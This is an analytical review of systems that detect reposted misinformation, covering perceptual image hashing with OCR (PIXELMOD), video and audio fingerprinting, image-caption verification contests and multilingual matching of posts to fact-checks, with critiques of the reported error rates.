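Paudel and colleagues noticed that Twitter had put a warning on a tweet with a false electoral map showing Trump winning in a landslide with 410 votes, but not on two other tweets with the same map. They built PIXELMOD to find such missed copies. It starts from a seed, a picture that the platform has already found misleading, and works in four stages.

1. It computes a perceptual hash for every picture in the collection. Paudel and colleagues tried pHash and PDQ and settled on PDQ.
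2. It stores the hashes in an index. They indexed 19.7 million images from tweets, about two thirds of them from a random 1% sample of Twitter in November and December 2020 and the rest from tweets about the US election.
3. It retrieves every picture whose hash is within 90 bits of the seed's.
4. It uses Google's OCR to extract the words from the seed and from each retrieved picture, and keeps the pictures whose words overlap enough with the seed's.

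The limit of 90 bits is nearly three times what Meta recommends for PDQ. It catches many more altered copies but also matches pictures unrelated to the seed. If unrelated hashes were random, each seed would match about two dozen unrelated pictures in a collection of this size, and real pictures collide more often. The OCR stage has to remove the unrelated pictures. It takes about 0.22 seconds per image, roughly ten times as long as hashing, but it runs only on pictures that have already matched, which Paudel and colleagues put at between 1% and 1.5% of the total.

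To compare two texts, the software breaks each one into overlapping runs of four, taken here to be characters. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in the two texts, the score is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This score is the number of runs that both texts contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. PIXELMOD keeps a picture if it scores at least 0.05, a very lenient threshold. "The dam has burst" and "the dam has not burst" share 12 of 20 runs, so they score 0.6. The check can therefore separate a banner about fraud from one about Biden's win, but it can't separate a claim from its denial, and a debunk that stamps "false" across the original picture would pass easily. If the seed contains no words, PIXELMOD skips the check and relies only on the loose hash limit.

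Paudel and colleagues chose these settings by experiment. They searched for copies of 50 pictures, using the widest limits they considered for both hashes, and labelled all 11,825 results by hand. Of these, 9,785 matched the search picture in both appearance and text. They then compared PIXELMOD with other methods.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, a network trained to classify images | 0.440 | 0.962 |
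| CLIP, a network for pictures and text, with the OCR words added | 0.883 | 0.828 |
| pHash, distance 6 | 0.995 | 0.596 |
| pHash, distance 8 | 0.991 | 0.707 |
| PDQ, distance 32 | 0.992 | 0.798 |
| PDQ, distance 40 | 0.975 | 0.838 |
| PIXELMOD | 0.990 | 0.979 |

The image classifiers had low precision because they treated any two pictures of Trump, or of Biden, as similar. Hashes with tight limits produced few false matches but missed between a sixth and two fifths of the copies. Because PIXELMOD also read the words, it could loosen the limit and recover most of those copies with almost no loss of precision.

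The comparison somewhat favors PIXELMOD. Paudel and colleagues scored it on the same images they had used to choose its settings, but tested the hash methods with limits from earlier studies. True matches were also so common in the test that accepting all 11,825 images would have given a precision of 0.83 with perfect recall, so the low scores of some rivals partly reflect unsuitable limits. I still expect PIXELMOD to outperform PDQ at distance 32 on new images, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

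### What PIXELMOD found, and how often it was wrong

Paudel and colleagues then looked for images that Twitter had missed. They began with 4,267 images from tweets that Twitter had labelled, but many of these were generic, such as a cartoon frog beside a text about election fraud. Searching for the frog would have flagged huge numbers of unrelated tweets. They kept 959 images that were directly about false election claims. (Two annotators had judged 186 of a first sample of 200 to be relevant, which is hard to square with so low a final number.)

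The hash search returned 50,439 images, and the text check cut these to 40,244 candidate tweets. They fell into only 258 groups of similar pictures, or about 156 tweets per group. Twitter had labelled 2,950 of the candidates, or 7.3%. Another 2,479 were no longer accessible, and without them the share is 7.8%. Twitter may also have reduced the reach of some tweets without labelling them, which outsiders could not see. These figures describe Twitter in 2020, so they are a poor guide to what X does now.

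To measure PIXELMOD's errors, Paudel and colleagues retrieved the images visually similar to 50 of the seeds and labelled them by hand, which gave a reference set of 10,387 images. PIXELMOD returned 10,172 images, of which 96 were wrong. Paudel and colleagues report a false detection rate of 0.99%, although 96 out of 10,172 is 0.94%.

Their miss rate of 2.06% needs a larger correction. They subtracted all 10,172 images PIXELMOD found from the 10,387 it should have found, which counts 96 wrong images as successes. PIXELMOD found 10,076 of the right images and missed 311, or 3.0%.

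Even 3.0% understates the miss rate, because the reference set came from the hash search itself. A copy whose hash was more than 90 bits from the seed's was left out of the set, so the test could not count it as a miss. In McKeown and Buchanan's measurements, adding a black border or mirroring a picture changed more than 90 bits on average, so the set would have excluded most copies with those edits. The true miss rate depends on how many people made such edits, which nobody measured.

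The error rate of about 1% covers only wrong matches, because the annotators checked whether pictures looked alike and carried similar words, and assumed that every such copy was misleading. They would have counted a journalist's tweet debunking the electoral map as a correct find. The rate of wrong labels would therefore be higher, and some of the tweets that Twitter left unlabelled probably deserved no label. Paudel and colleagues recommend that human moderators make the final decision, and say that platforms may find even a 1% error rate too high for automatic labelling.

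### Checking a picture against its caption

Hashing and OCR don't process the text a user types above a picture. *UNMATCH* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of system that do use this caption. Some judge the picture and caption without outside evidence, and others search for such evidence, including earlier appearances of the picture.

Detectors that use both the picture and the caption now score highly on benchmarks. Prasad and Chakravarthi (2026), in *MiD-VLM*, adapted a vision-language model to detect captions that change the story of a genuine image. On the validation part of the DGM4+ dataset, it reached an F1 score of 0.968, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. However, *NepOOC-M* (2026), which covers Nepali and English, reports that the caption alone was often enough to score well, largely because of how the researchers had built the benchmark. A model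 can then succeed without comparing anything with the picture. *UNMATCH* controls for this by including a text-only model, and its own method, which compares parts of the caption with parts of the picture, scored higher.

Some false captions don't contradict the picture, so no amount of training will let a system detect them from the picture and caption alone. A photograph of a boat sinking in 2016 looks much like one from 2023, so the system has to know where the photograph came from.

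Comparing two captions is simpler if someone has already established the true one. Frade and colleagues collected 11,088 pairs of statements about the same picture or video, in 64 languages, and tested whether models could tell when the two statements could not both be true. Without extra training, five small open models did little better than chance, with accuracies between 49% and 64% on a balanced test in English translation, mostly because they called too many pairs contradictory. After training, the best of them reached an F1 score of 0.912. Larger models seem to need less extra training. GPT-5, which the researchers used to label part of the data, had a precision of 88.7% against manual checks, though they had refined its instructions on the same pairs.

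Some of the gain from training may come from the model learning to recognise the style of headlines, because each contradictory pair joins a false claim with the headline of a fact-check, while each consistent pair joins two claims. On COSMOS, an older English dataset, training raised the same model's score only from 0.833 to 0.851. Frade and colleagues also note that the method needs the original context, which is often hard to find.

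Software can look for that context on the web. Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking* (2022), published an early method that makes three comparisons:

- It runs a reverse image search, collects captions and titles from the pages where the picture appeared, and compares them with the caption under test.
- It searches the web for the caption's words and compares the images that come back with the picture.
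- It compares the picture and the caption directly.

A classifier then combines the results. In one example, a caption placed David Cameron on a campaign visit to Essex, but the pages found by the image search described him speaking in Jamaica. The test pairs were artificial, since software had matched real news photographs with captions from other real stories.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder contest with real claims. A verdict counted only if the system also produced adequate evidence for it. The winner scored 54.6%, compared with 11.4% for the organisers' baseline. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes a much cheaper system, which came third with 34.7% using one reverse image search per picture and one model query per claim.

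The evidence requirement matters because nearly all the claims were false. *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second, with 53.7%, and also reports how often its verdict alone was right. The best version, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was right on 90.1% of the development claims, but 92.8% of those claims were false, so always answering "refuted" would have been right more often. The same system reached 73.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models would probably do better still.

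These checks are also slow. The Gemini 3 Pro version took about six minutes per claim. A version with a small open model took almost eight minutes, but the researchers cut that to 76 seconds by shrinking the pictures to an eighth of their size, with little loss of quality. At that rate, one processor could check about 1,100 claims a day. A platform could run this check on posts that are already spreading widely, but not on every upload.

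The baseline's reverse image search also returned no context for 13% of claims, according to a finding cited in *REVEAL* (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, 2026). The paper's own system, which scored 23.6%, deliberately searched for words such as "hoax" and "false", which sometimes led it to reject true claims. One such claim was that a balanced rock in Finland had stood in place for 11,000 years. The system found a source that gave 11,500 years and called the claim false. The development set contained only four supported claims, so the contest barely measures how often these systems would flag true posts.

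## Matching copies of video and audio

Copy matching is cheap enough to run on every upload, as web searches for context are not, but video makes it much more expensive. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contain 18,000 pictures and a soundtrack. People also edit videos in ways that have no equivalent for photographs:

- They cut a clip out of longer footage, or insert one into a new video.
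- They speed the video up or slow it down, which moves every frame to a different time.
- They add captions and stickers, or shrink the video into a corner of another one (picture-in-picture), as in reaction videos.
- They keep the picture and replace the sound, or keep the sound and replace the picture.

### One fingerprint for a whole video

Facebook released a video tool, TMK+PDQF, together with PDQ in 2019. TMK stands for temporal matching kernel. The method came from a collaboration between Facebook's researchers and an Italian university laboratory, and Facebook was already using it to find harmful videos, according to AImageLab's *LAMV is being used at Facebook to detect harmful content* (2019).

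1. The software converts the video to a fixed frame rate, so that copies saved at different rates produce comparable frames.
2. For each frame it computes PDQ's 256 pattern strengths but skips the last step, which would turn them into bits.
3. It averages the strengths over all the frames.
4. It adds up the frames again, this time weighting them by waves that rise and fall over the length of the video. If $x_t$ is the list of strengths at time $t$, each wave frequency $\omega$ gives two sums:

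$$a_\omega = \sum_t x_t \cos(\omega t), \qquad b_\omega = \sum_t x_t \sin(\omega t)$$

The weighted sums record the order of the frames, which the plain average does not. If a copy starts $d$ seconds late, each pair $(a_\omega, b_\omega)$ rotates by the angle $\omega d$, so the software can test many possible delays without going back to the frames.

According to Meta, the resulting fingerprint takes up 256 KB however long the video is. The fixed size makes searching simple, but the fingerprint averages all the scenes together. Suppose that a bank contains a ten-minute false video about the dam, made up of 60 unrelated ten-second scenes, and that someone uploads one of those scenes. If unrelated scenes have a similarity of 0 and identical ones 1, the similarity between the clip's average and the whole video's average is $1/\sqrt{60}$, or about 0.13, which is far too low to count as a match.

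### Matching frame by frame

Meta's other open tool, vPDQ, keeps a separate hash for each sampled frame, for example one per second. According to PyPI's *Python bindings for Facebook VPDQ hash*, the software applies PDQ's usual quality and distance limits and counts a frame as matched if any frame of the other video is close enough. It then computes the share of frames matched in the banked video and in the upload, and the operator sets a minimum for each. In the documentation's example, at least 80% of the banked video must match, and the upload has no minimum.

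Those minimums decide which clips the tool finds. The table assumes one frame per second and perfect frame matches.

| Upload | Banked video matched | Upload matched | Found if 80% of the banked video must match | Found if 80% of the upload must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-second clip of a banked 10-minute video | 1.7% | 100% | No | Yes |
| A 10-minute video containing a banked 10-second clip | 100% | 1.7% | Yes | No |
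| A 10-minute video containing 10 seconds of a banked 10-minute video | 1.7% | 1.7% | No | No |

So vPDQ finds the dam clip only if the operator bases matches on the share of the upload's frames that appear in the banked video. The example setting suits a bank of short false clips, since people often pad such clips with other material. But it also matches fact-checkers' videos that play the clip to debunk it. Banking misleading edits of real footage can cause false matches too. If a bank contains a ten-second excerpt chosen to reverse a speech's meaning, every honest upload of the full speech contains all the banked frames and matches.

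vPDQ treats the frames as an unordered collection, so it can't tell whether matching frames occur in the same sequence. It also inherits PDQ's weaknesses, including its failure on small crops.

### Lining up the frames in time

The third row of the table needs time alignment. A network such as SSCD turns each sampled frame of both videos into a descriptor. The software then builds a grid in which row $i$ and column $j$ show how similar second $i$ of the upload is to second $j$ of the banked video. A copied passage appears in the grid as a diagonal streak of high values. If the upload contains ten seconds that begin four minutes into the original, its first copied second matches second 240, the next matches second 241, and so on. In general,

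$$t_{\text{original}} = \alpha\, t_{\text{upload}} + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the offset and $\alpha$ the change of speed. Playing the clip 25% faster tilts the streak to $\alpha = 1.25$. Isolated chance matches don't form a line, so ten aligned frames are much stronger evidence than ten scattered ones.

Blank frames need special treatment because they look alike whatever video they come from. In *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge*, Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2023) found that SSCD failed completely on video when they scaled every descriptor to the same length and did not correct for this similarity.

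As with images, large systems shortlist candidates before comparing them in detail. *Cross-lingual and multimodal near-duplicate search methods* (Karageorgiou, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from EU research projects that searches with one vector per video, then runs a frame-level network on the results. On FIVR-200K, a collection of about 200,000 videos, the network reached a micro average precision of 89.3% at detecting shared scenes, compared with 55.4% for LAMV, a whole-video method closely related to TMK+PDQF. On a dataset of videos of the same events, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.7% and 80.6%. *CreaTrace* (2026) describes a similar system, MLT-Dedup, which retrieves short clips and then matches their frames.

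The similarity threshold also determines what kind of match a system reports. Karageorgiou and colleagues ran their system on about 43,000 Facebook and YouTube posts about the war in Ukraine. A threshold of 0.85 grouped videos of the same incident, and the threshold had to be slightly above 0.95 to limit the groups to copies. A platform that used the lower threshold to apply fact-checks could label an accurate video of an event because someone else had posted a false one.

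### The cost of an hour of video

Sampling more frames per second improves the chance of finding short clips but takes more storage and computation. The table compares the space that different fingerprints need. The last column is based on 20 million uploads a day, the figure for YouTube quoted in *Contrastive learning for video reuse detection* (2026). I assumed an average length of one minute, which is probably too short.

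| Fingerprint | Per hour of video | Per day of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ, one frame per second | 115 KB | 38 GB |
| Compact video descriptor | 225 KB | 75 GB |
| TMK+PDQF | 256 KB per video of any length | 5.2 TB |
| SSCD, one frame per second | 7.4 MB | 2.5 TB |
| ViSiL, a frame-level network | 243 MB | 81 TB |

*Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection* (Fojcik and Syga, 2025) quotes speeds that earlier work measured on 30-second videos. At those speeds, ViSiL would take about 18 seconds to process an hour of video, and the compact descriptor would take 0.7 seconds. TMK+PDQF takes less space than one PDQ hash per second only for videos longer than about two and a quarter hours. Its advantage is faster searching, since each video has one fingerprint of fixed size.

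A bank of debunked videos is small enough for almost any of these methods. Indexing all the older uploads takes much more storage and computing. Sampling one frame every ten seconds instead of every second would cut storage by 90%, but it would leave only about one frame to match in a ten-second clip.

### Audio fingerprints

Sound offers a second way to find a copy. The usual method resembles the one that the song-recognition app Shazam made famous.

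1. The software cuts the soundtrack into short overlapping slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice.
2. It keeps only the peaks, which are stronger than everything near them and tend to survive compression and background noise.
3. It pairs each peak with a few later ones and stores the two frequencies, the gap between them and the time at which the pair occurs.
4. It looks up the upload's pairs in the bank and checks the time differences. If the upload is a clip that starts 240 seconds into a banked recording, the true matches all occur 240 seconds later in the recording than in the clip, while chance matches have scattered differences.

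Because audio matching compares small pieces, it finds clips without extra work. It also helps when the picture has changed, since cropping, mirroring or shrinking a video into a corner doesn't change the soundtrack. *MatchLM2Lite* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on TikTok videos. With the threshold set for 80% precision, a model that used only the picture found 43.4% of copies. Adding sound raised this to 54.6%, while adding text instead raised it only to 43.6%.

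An audio fingerprint fails if someone replaces the voice, because a different speaker or an AI-made voice reading the same false script produces different peaks. The system then has to compare the words. Changing the speed shifts the frequencies of the peaks and the gaps between them, which can also prevent a match unless the designers have allowed for it. Music causes false matches, because thousands of unrelated videos may use the same song.

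An audio fingerprint matches the sound and not the caption, so it cannot detect a false caption on a true recording, such as a siren test posted as the alarm for the dam. Image hashes have the same limitation with out-of-context photographs.

### The 2023 Video Similarity Challenge

Meta's public contest in video copy detection, held from December 2022 to April 2023, had two tasks. In the detection task, programs had to find which videos shared footage with a reference collection. In the localisation task, they also had to give the start and end of each copied passage in both videos.

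The final test used 8,015 query videos and about 40,000 reference videos, and 1,840 of the queries contained copied footage. Software inserted the copied passages into other videos and applied several edits to each, such as crops, overlays, speed changes and simulated screenshots. The organisers removed all sound for privacy, so the results don't cover audio matching.

The video contest's organisers scored detection by micro average precision, as in the 2021 image contest. For localisation, they based precision and recall on overlap in time. If a copied passage ran from second 20 to second 30 in both videos and a program reported seconds 25 to 35 in both, its precision and recall would each be 0.5. Detection programs could use an average of at most one descriptor per second of video, and no program could spend more than ten seconds on a query.

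| | Detection | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (WeChat, owned by Tencent) | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Second place | 85.1% | 77.1% |
| Third place | 83.6% | 70.4% |
| Organisers' baseline, using SSCD | 60.5% | 44.1% |

Speed changes were among the easiest edits to handle because the programs compared individual frames. The hardest were crops, screenshot overlays and edits that mixed frames from several videos.

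The winning method, described in *A Dual-level Detection Method for Video Copy Detection* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), combined descriptors with a filter that rejected any query that looked unedited. The filter raised the score because every copy in the contest had been edited. Pizzi and colleagues noted that this exploited a bias in the dataset and wouldn't be realistic in practice.

Fojcik and Syga later gave the winning system 100 exact copies of reference videos, and it recognised none of them. This is a serious flaw because plain re-uploads are common. *ClimateVID* (2026) reports that 39.6% of 129,955 videos collected from social media were duplicates of others in the collection. The researchers found them by hashing two frames per video, the first and last that weren't black, which takes little computation but misses trimmed copies.

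### Video copy detection in 2025 and 2026

Fojcik and Syga also tested changes in timing, using 1,681 queries from the contest's training data. The winning system's score fell from 0.934 to 0.871 when videos played 50% faster, and to 0.371 when brief blackouts hit the frames it sampled. Their own method picks frames between scene changes instead of at fixed intervals, and scored 0.884 under the same blackouts. They didn't test blackouts aimed at the frames their method picks. They also report the same score, 0.3705, for both the winning system and one of their own rejected variants, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

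The method's score did not change at different speeds, but the test altered only the playback rate and kept every frame. Editing software that drops or blends frames might affect the score.

Fan and colleagues, who work at TikTok, published the most detailed recent account of a system in live use. The system checks all newly published TikTok videos for unoriginal content, whether or not it is false. It finds the banked video that looks most like the new one, and a small model then compares their pictures, sound and text and gives the pair a score. The recommendation system shows videos with high scores to fewer people. The whole process takes less than 30 seconds, and the model handles about 2,800 pairs a second on average. To reduce the computation, TikTok trained the small model to imitate a larger one. The small model needs 0.86 trillion operations per pair, compared with 25.4 trillion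 for the larger one.

The small model reached F-scores of 98.7% and 97.2% on two public benchmarks, but on TikTok's own data, at 80% precision, it found 66.9% of copies and the larger model found 75.9%. The public benchmarks test whether two videos share footage, while TikTok's annotators had the harder task of judging whether a video added enough to count as original. Detecting misinformation falls somewhere between these tasks, since a platform needs to know whether an edit has changed the claim.

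The 66.9% also overstates how many copies the system catches in use. TikTok built the test from pairs that a visual search had already found, so a copy that the search missed could not count as a failure. The live system also searches by appearance and compares sound only afterwards, so a false recording placed over entirely new pictures would probably never reach the model.

In a two-week trial, the new model reduced views of copied videos by 2.5% compared with a version that used only pictures.

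### What TikTok and YouTube disclose

TikTok has said that it matches known false content, but has published much less about this than about its originality system. Keenan (2022), in *An update on our work to counter misinformation*, reported that TikTok had become better at detecting "known misleading audio and imagery" and that moderators confirmed violations before removing videos. Fact-checkers had flagged 33 new claims, which led TikTok to remove 58,000 videos, or about 1,760 per claim. Some were probably new videos making the same claim, so the figure doesn't show how many copies the matching found. TikTok's later page, *Combating harmful misinformation*, gives "repetitions of previously debunked content" as an example of misinformation that technology alone can handle.

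Neither statement includes a matching method, a threshold or an error rate. In a September 2025 report under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, TikTok said it had proactively removed more than 97% of the videos that broke its integrity and authenticity rules in the first half of the year. That figure can only cover violations that TikTok knew about, so it doesn't measure the share of all violations that TikTok caught.

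Some of the secrecy comes from fear of helping evaders. Fan and colleagues withhold the details of TikTok's originality policy for that reason, and the EU code's advertising section, as quoted in TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), warns companies against disclosing information that would make evasion easier. But a platform could publish its precision on debunked videos without revealing much about how to avoid a match.

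YouTube's best-known matching system is Content ID, which compares the picture and sound of uploads with files supplied by copyright owners. YouTube also helped found GIFCT, an industry group through which companies share hashes of terrorist material. Both show that YouTube can match video on a large scale, but they deal with copyright and terrorism, so they don't show how YouTube treats copies of debunked videos.

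## Matching the same claim in other words and languages

Comparing pictures, frames or sounds only finds posts that reuse the same material. It misses a post by someone who hears that the dam has burst and repeats the rumour in their own words or in another language. To apply an earlier verdict to such a post, a platform needs claim matching, which compares the claims made in posts. Researchers usually treat this as a search problem, with the post as the query and a database of fact-checks as the collection to search.

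### Four steps from a post to a verdict

Suppose a fact-checker has rated the claim "The dam above the town burst on Tuesday night" false. On Wednesday someone posts, "Wake up people!! Officials are hiding it, the reservoir wall gave way last night."

1. The software extracts the claim. It drops the opening shout, keeps the part that someone could check, and ideally uses the post's date to turn "last night" into Tuesday. If the words are inside a picture, it has to read them first, as KInIT's *Multimodal Fact-Check Retrieval*, from a Slovak research institute, explains. Many research systems skip extraction and search with the whole post.
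2. It retrieves candidates, perhaps 50 fact-checks out of 100,000 or more, by word overlap, by meaning or by both.
3. It reranks them with a slower model that reads the post and each candidate together.
4. It decides whether the verdict on any candidate also applies to the post.

The standard formula for word overlap is BM25, which search engines have used for decades. In a simplified form, the score of fact-check $d$ for post $q$ is

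$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \log\frac{N}{n_w} \cdot \frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w + k\,(1 - b + b\,\ell_d/\bar{\ell})}$$

where $N$ is the number of fact-checks, $n_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, $f_w$ how often $w$ occurs in $d$, $\ell_d$ the length of $d$, $\bar{\ell}$ the average length, and $k$ and $b$ constants. The logarithm makes rare words count most. Among 145,000 fact-checks, a word that occurs in 30 of them has a weight of 8.5, while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The Wednesday post shares only "the" and "night" with the checked claim, so BM25 would probably rank the right fact-check far down the list.

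Sentence descriptors can match a claim that has been reworded. They work like the descriptors for pictures, except that training places texts with similar meanings close together, so "the reservoir wall gave way" ends up near "the dam burst". A multilingual network does the same across languages. Meta's LASER, for example, places sentences from many languages in a shared space, so a German version of the rumour should end up near an English fact-check.

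However, a sentence and its denial usually get similar descriptors because they are about the same thing, which makes the fourth step the hardest. The table shows how many of the checked claim's eight different words appear in each of four possible posts.

| New post | Words shared | Does the verdict "false" apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The reservoir wall gave way last night | 2 of 8 | Yes |
| The dam above the town burst on Tuesday night, killing 12 people | 8 of 8 | Yes |
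| The dam above the town did not burst on Tuesday night | 8 of 8 | No, the post denies the claim |
| The dam above the town burst in 1987 | 5 of 8 | No, the post is about another event |

The last column follows the logical rule that if the post's claim $P$ implies the checked claim $C$, and $C$ is false, then $P$ is false too. If instead $C$ implies $P$, $P$ may be true even though $C$ is false. For example, if a fact-checker rejected "the dam burst, killing 12 people" because three people had died, the verdict would not apply to a post that said only that the dam had burst. Different numbers cause a similar problem, since a verdict against "900 homes flooded" does not apply to a post that gives the true figure of 90.

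Real matches can be much less obvious, because a post may never state the fact-checked claim outright. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German post arguing that a turnout below 50% would make the "occupier statute" invalid. The matching fact-check covers the claim "Germany is an occupied country", which the post's argument depends on.

### Success in the top ten

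Researchers often score the search with success@10, the share of posts for which at least one correct fact-check appears among the first ten results:

$$\text{success@10} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\text{a correct fact-check is in the top ten for post } i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of posts, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If four posts each have one correct fact-check, and the system ranks those fact-checks 1st, 6th, 14th and 2nd for their respective posts, then three of the four are in the top ten and success@10 is 0.75.

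This measure suits a fact-checker who can scan a list, but it is a poor guide to automatic labelling, because 37 of the system's 40 results in the example were wrong. Test posts also usually have a correct fact-check in the collection, but most posts on a platform have none.

### Scores by language

In 2020, Shaar and colleagues built the first benchmark for finding previously checked claims. *Where Are the Facts?* (Vo and Lee, 2020) matched 13,091 English tweets with articles from Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites. One tweet carried a fake quotation in which Barack Obama refused to leave office if Donald Trump won. Snopes had debunked the quotation two months earlier, but the tweet still got more than 28,000 retweets. The three people who labelled each pair agreed only moderately, mainly because many pairs shared a topic but not a claim. For example, one tweet was about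 Hillary Clinton's emails, while the article paired with it examined whether she had given uranium to Russia.

MultiClaim, released in 2023, extended the task to many languages. It links 28,092 posts in 27 languages to 205,751 fact-checked claims in 39 languages from 142 organisations. The links are reliable because they come from fact-checkers, but many correct links are missing, especially between languages.

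Peng and colleagues used MultiClaim and newer data for SemEval-2025 Task 7, a public contest in which 31 teams submitted test entries. One track matched posts to fact-checks in the same language, and the other searched fact-checks in every language at once. The table gives success@10 for the winning team, PINGAN AI, and for BM25 run on English translations.

| Post language | Fact-checks searched | Winner | BM25 |
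|---|---|---|---|
| English | 145,287 | 91.6% | 75.0% |
| Portuguese | 32,598 | 92.6% | 75.4% |
| Spanish | 25,440 | 97.4% | 79.6% |
| Arabic | 21,153 | 98.6% | 84.6% |
| Turkish | 12,536 | 94.8% | 79.0% |
| Polish | 8,796 | 92.6% | 73.2% |
| German | 7,485 | 95.8% | 81.2% |
| French | 6,316 | 97.2% | 82.2% |
| Malay | 686 | 100.0% | 91.4% |
| Thai | 583 | 99.5% | 90.7% |
| Average of the ten | | 96.0% | 81.2% |
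| Cross-language track | 272,447 | 85.9% | 60.3% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the generally lower scores in Turkish and Polish to the lack of training examples in those languages. But the winner scored lowest in English, which had plenty of training examples and by far the largest collection to search. The near-perfect scores in Malay and Thai are probably due largely to their tiny collections.

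The true gap between the tracks could be larger or smaller than ten points. About 36% of the pairs in the cross-language test were in the same language, because the organisers mixed some in to stop teams from exploiting the design. If the winner did as well on those as in the other track, it scored only about 80% on the rest. But because of the missing links, a system can return a correct fact-check in another language and get no credit. The results are also weak evidence about most language combinations, since posts in Hindi with English fact-checks made up 44% of the pairs.

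According to Peng and colleagues, about 15% of the links in the original MultiClaim data depend on a picture or video, so text alone can't establish the match. The winner still scored 96% from text, which suggests that ten guesses are often enough to find the right fact-check from its topic.

PINGAN AI published no description of its system. Of the five best teams that did, three trained their sentence descriptors much as Pizzi and colleagues trained SSCD for pictures, using each post and its fact-check as a matching pair. Several added "hard negatives", fact-checks that seem to match a post but don't. Reranking helped less consistently. In the same-language track, one team used a large language model to rerank 50 candidates and reached 93.8%, and another reached 93.8% without reranking.

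Reranking made a clearer difference in a related 2026 contest, in which systems had to find the scientific paper behind a post in English, German or French. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports that reranking with a language model raised the average score from 0.639 to 0.742. A system scored 1 for a post if it ranked the right paper first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to fifth.

### What language models improve and worsen

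Language models can also make the final decision on whether a fact-check is relevant to a post. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks in 20 languages. People had judged 16% of the pairs relevant. The best models had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant pairs) above 80 out of 100, compared with about 46 for a model that rejected every pair. Scores fell by about 4.5% on average when the post and the fact-check were in different languages. Translating both into English usually helped, particularly with smaller models and less common languages.

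Vykopal and colleagues then read 420 wrong answers and the models' written reasoning for them. In about 65% of these answers, the model had matched two texts because both were about the same topic, such as vaccination, or quoted the same person. The same mistake had caused disagreement among Vo and Lee's labellers.

Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues followed up with newer open models in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025). Their best model, Qwen3 14B, scored 85.2 within a language and 78.2 across languages. It lost 9.2 points when prompted with a bare question in the post's own language instead of English, but a fuller description of the task removed most such losses. They also found that descriptor searches return some fact-checks far too often, whatever the post is about. Simple or generic wording may be one cause,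 in which case a common debunk could be matched to unrelated posts.

The Bluesky experiment by Arora and colleagues shows how newer models fail. The smaller models more often confused a related topic with a match, but even the most precise model made some subtle errors:

- It filled gaps in the post with information from the note. A post said that "that guy" was only sorry because he got caught, and the model decided that he was the celebrity in the note, although the post named nobody.
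- It could miss a difference in time. A note correcting a claim that a country was at 55°C today does not apply to a forecast of 55°C tomorrow.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the model first check whether both texts concern the same person and event, and only then whether the correction applies. Notes can also go out of date when a policy or court case changes, and better matching would not fix that.

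### From a verdict to the posts that repeat it

A fact-checker starts with a post and looks for an earlier verdict, but a platform often needs to start with a verdict and find the posts that repeat the claim. In *LAMBRETTA*, Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues (2022) built a system for this, starting with 2,244 tweets that Twitter had labelled around the 2020 US election.

1. Lambretta splits each tweet into statements, and a classifier keeps those that assert something checkable. This produced 900 claims.
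2. It picks between two and five keywords for each claim, such as "michigan, dead, ballot" for a claim about votes cast for dead people. Generic keywords return unrelated tweets, and overly specific ones miss rewordings. A ranking model therefore tries the possible combinations, using signals such as how many tweets each one returns and how closely those tweets resemble the claim.
3. It retrieves every tweet that contains all the chosen keywords.

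In a collection of about 4 million tweets about alleged voter fraud, Lambretta found 101,353 candidates for labelling. Twitter had labelled only 4.3% of those that the researchers could still check. It was also inconsistent with similar wording. Among 17,241 pairs of nearly identical tweets in which it had labelled at least one, it had labelled both in only 22%.

One researcher read 1,500 of the unlabelled candidates and found that 59 (3.9%) had nothing to do with the claim, a precision of 96%. Another 122 questioned or debunked the claim and 15 were satire. If labels on those count as errors, precision could be as low as 87%. Twitter seems to have considered whether a tweet supported the claim, since it had labelled 20% of the tweets that amplified a claim and only 3% of those that countered it. Paudel and colleagues would leave the final decision to moderators, as with PIXELMOD.

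Lambretta's reported share of missed tweets, 18.8%, is probably too low. The test used 60 of the 200 claims used to develop the ranking model and counted only tweets containing keywords that a person had picked, so a tweet that made the same claim without those words could not count as missed. Lambretta beat sentence descriptors in the same test, perhaps because nearly every tweet in the collection was about election fraud and their descriptors were all fairly similar.

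Arora and colleagues ran a similar search in 2026 with descriptors and a language model. Cheap filters discarded about 99% of the posts, a descriptor search found the three closest notes for each remaining post, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether any of them applied. Of 906 posts that people had already matched to a note, the filters and the search missed only nine, and the model rejected another 262, leaving 70.1%. Recall over the whole stream would be lower, because similar search methods had found those 906 posts. The system cost about $151 per million posts, nearly all of it for the language model, so a platform with a billion posts a day would pay about $150,000 a day.

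### Why Meta sent reworded posts to fact-checkers

In 2020 Meta's software put warnings on copies of debunked pictures, but new variations of a claim could go to fact-checkers for review. LASER helped the software match differently worded versions of the same claim, such as "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe". Meta wrote that finding such variations depends heavily on context, because posts about similar things can make very different claims.

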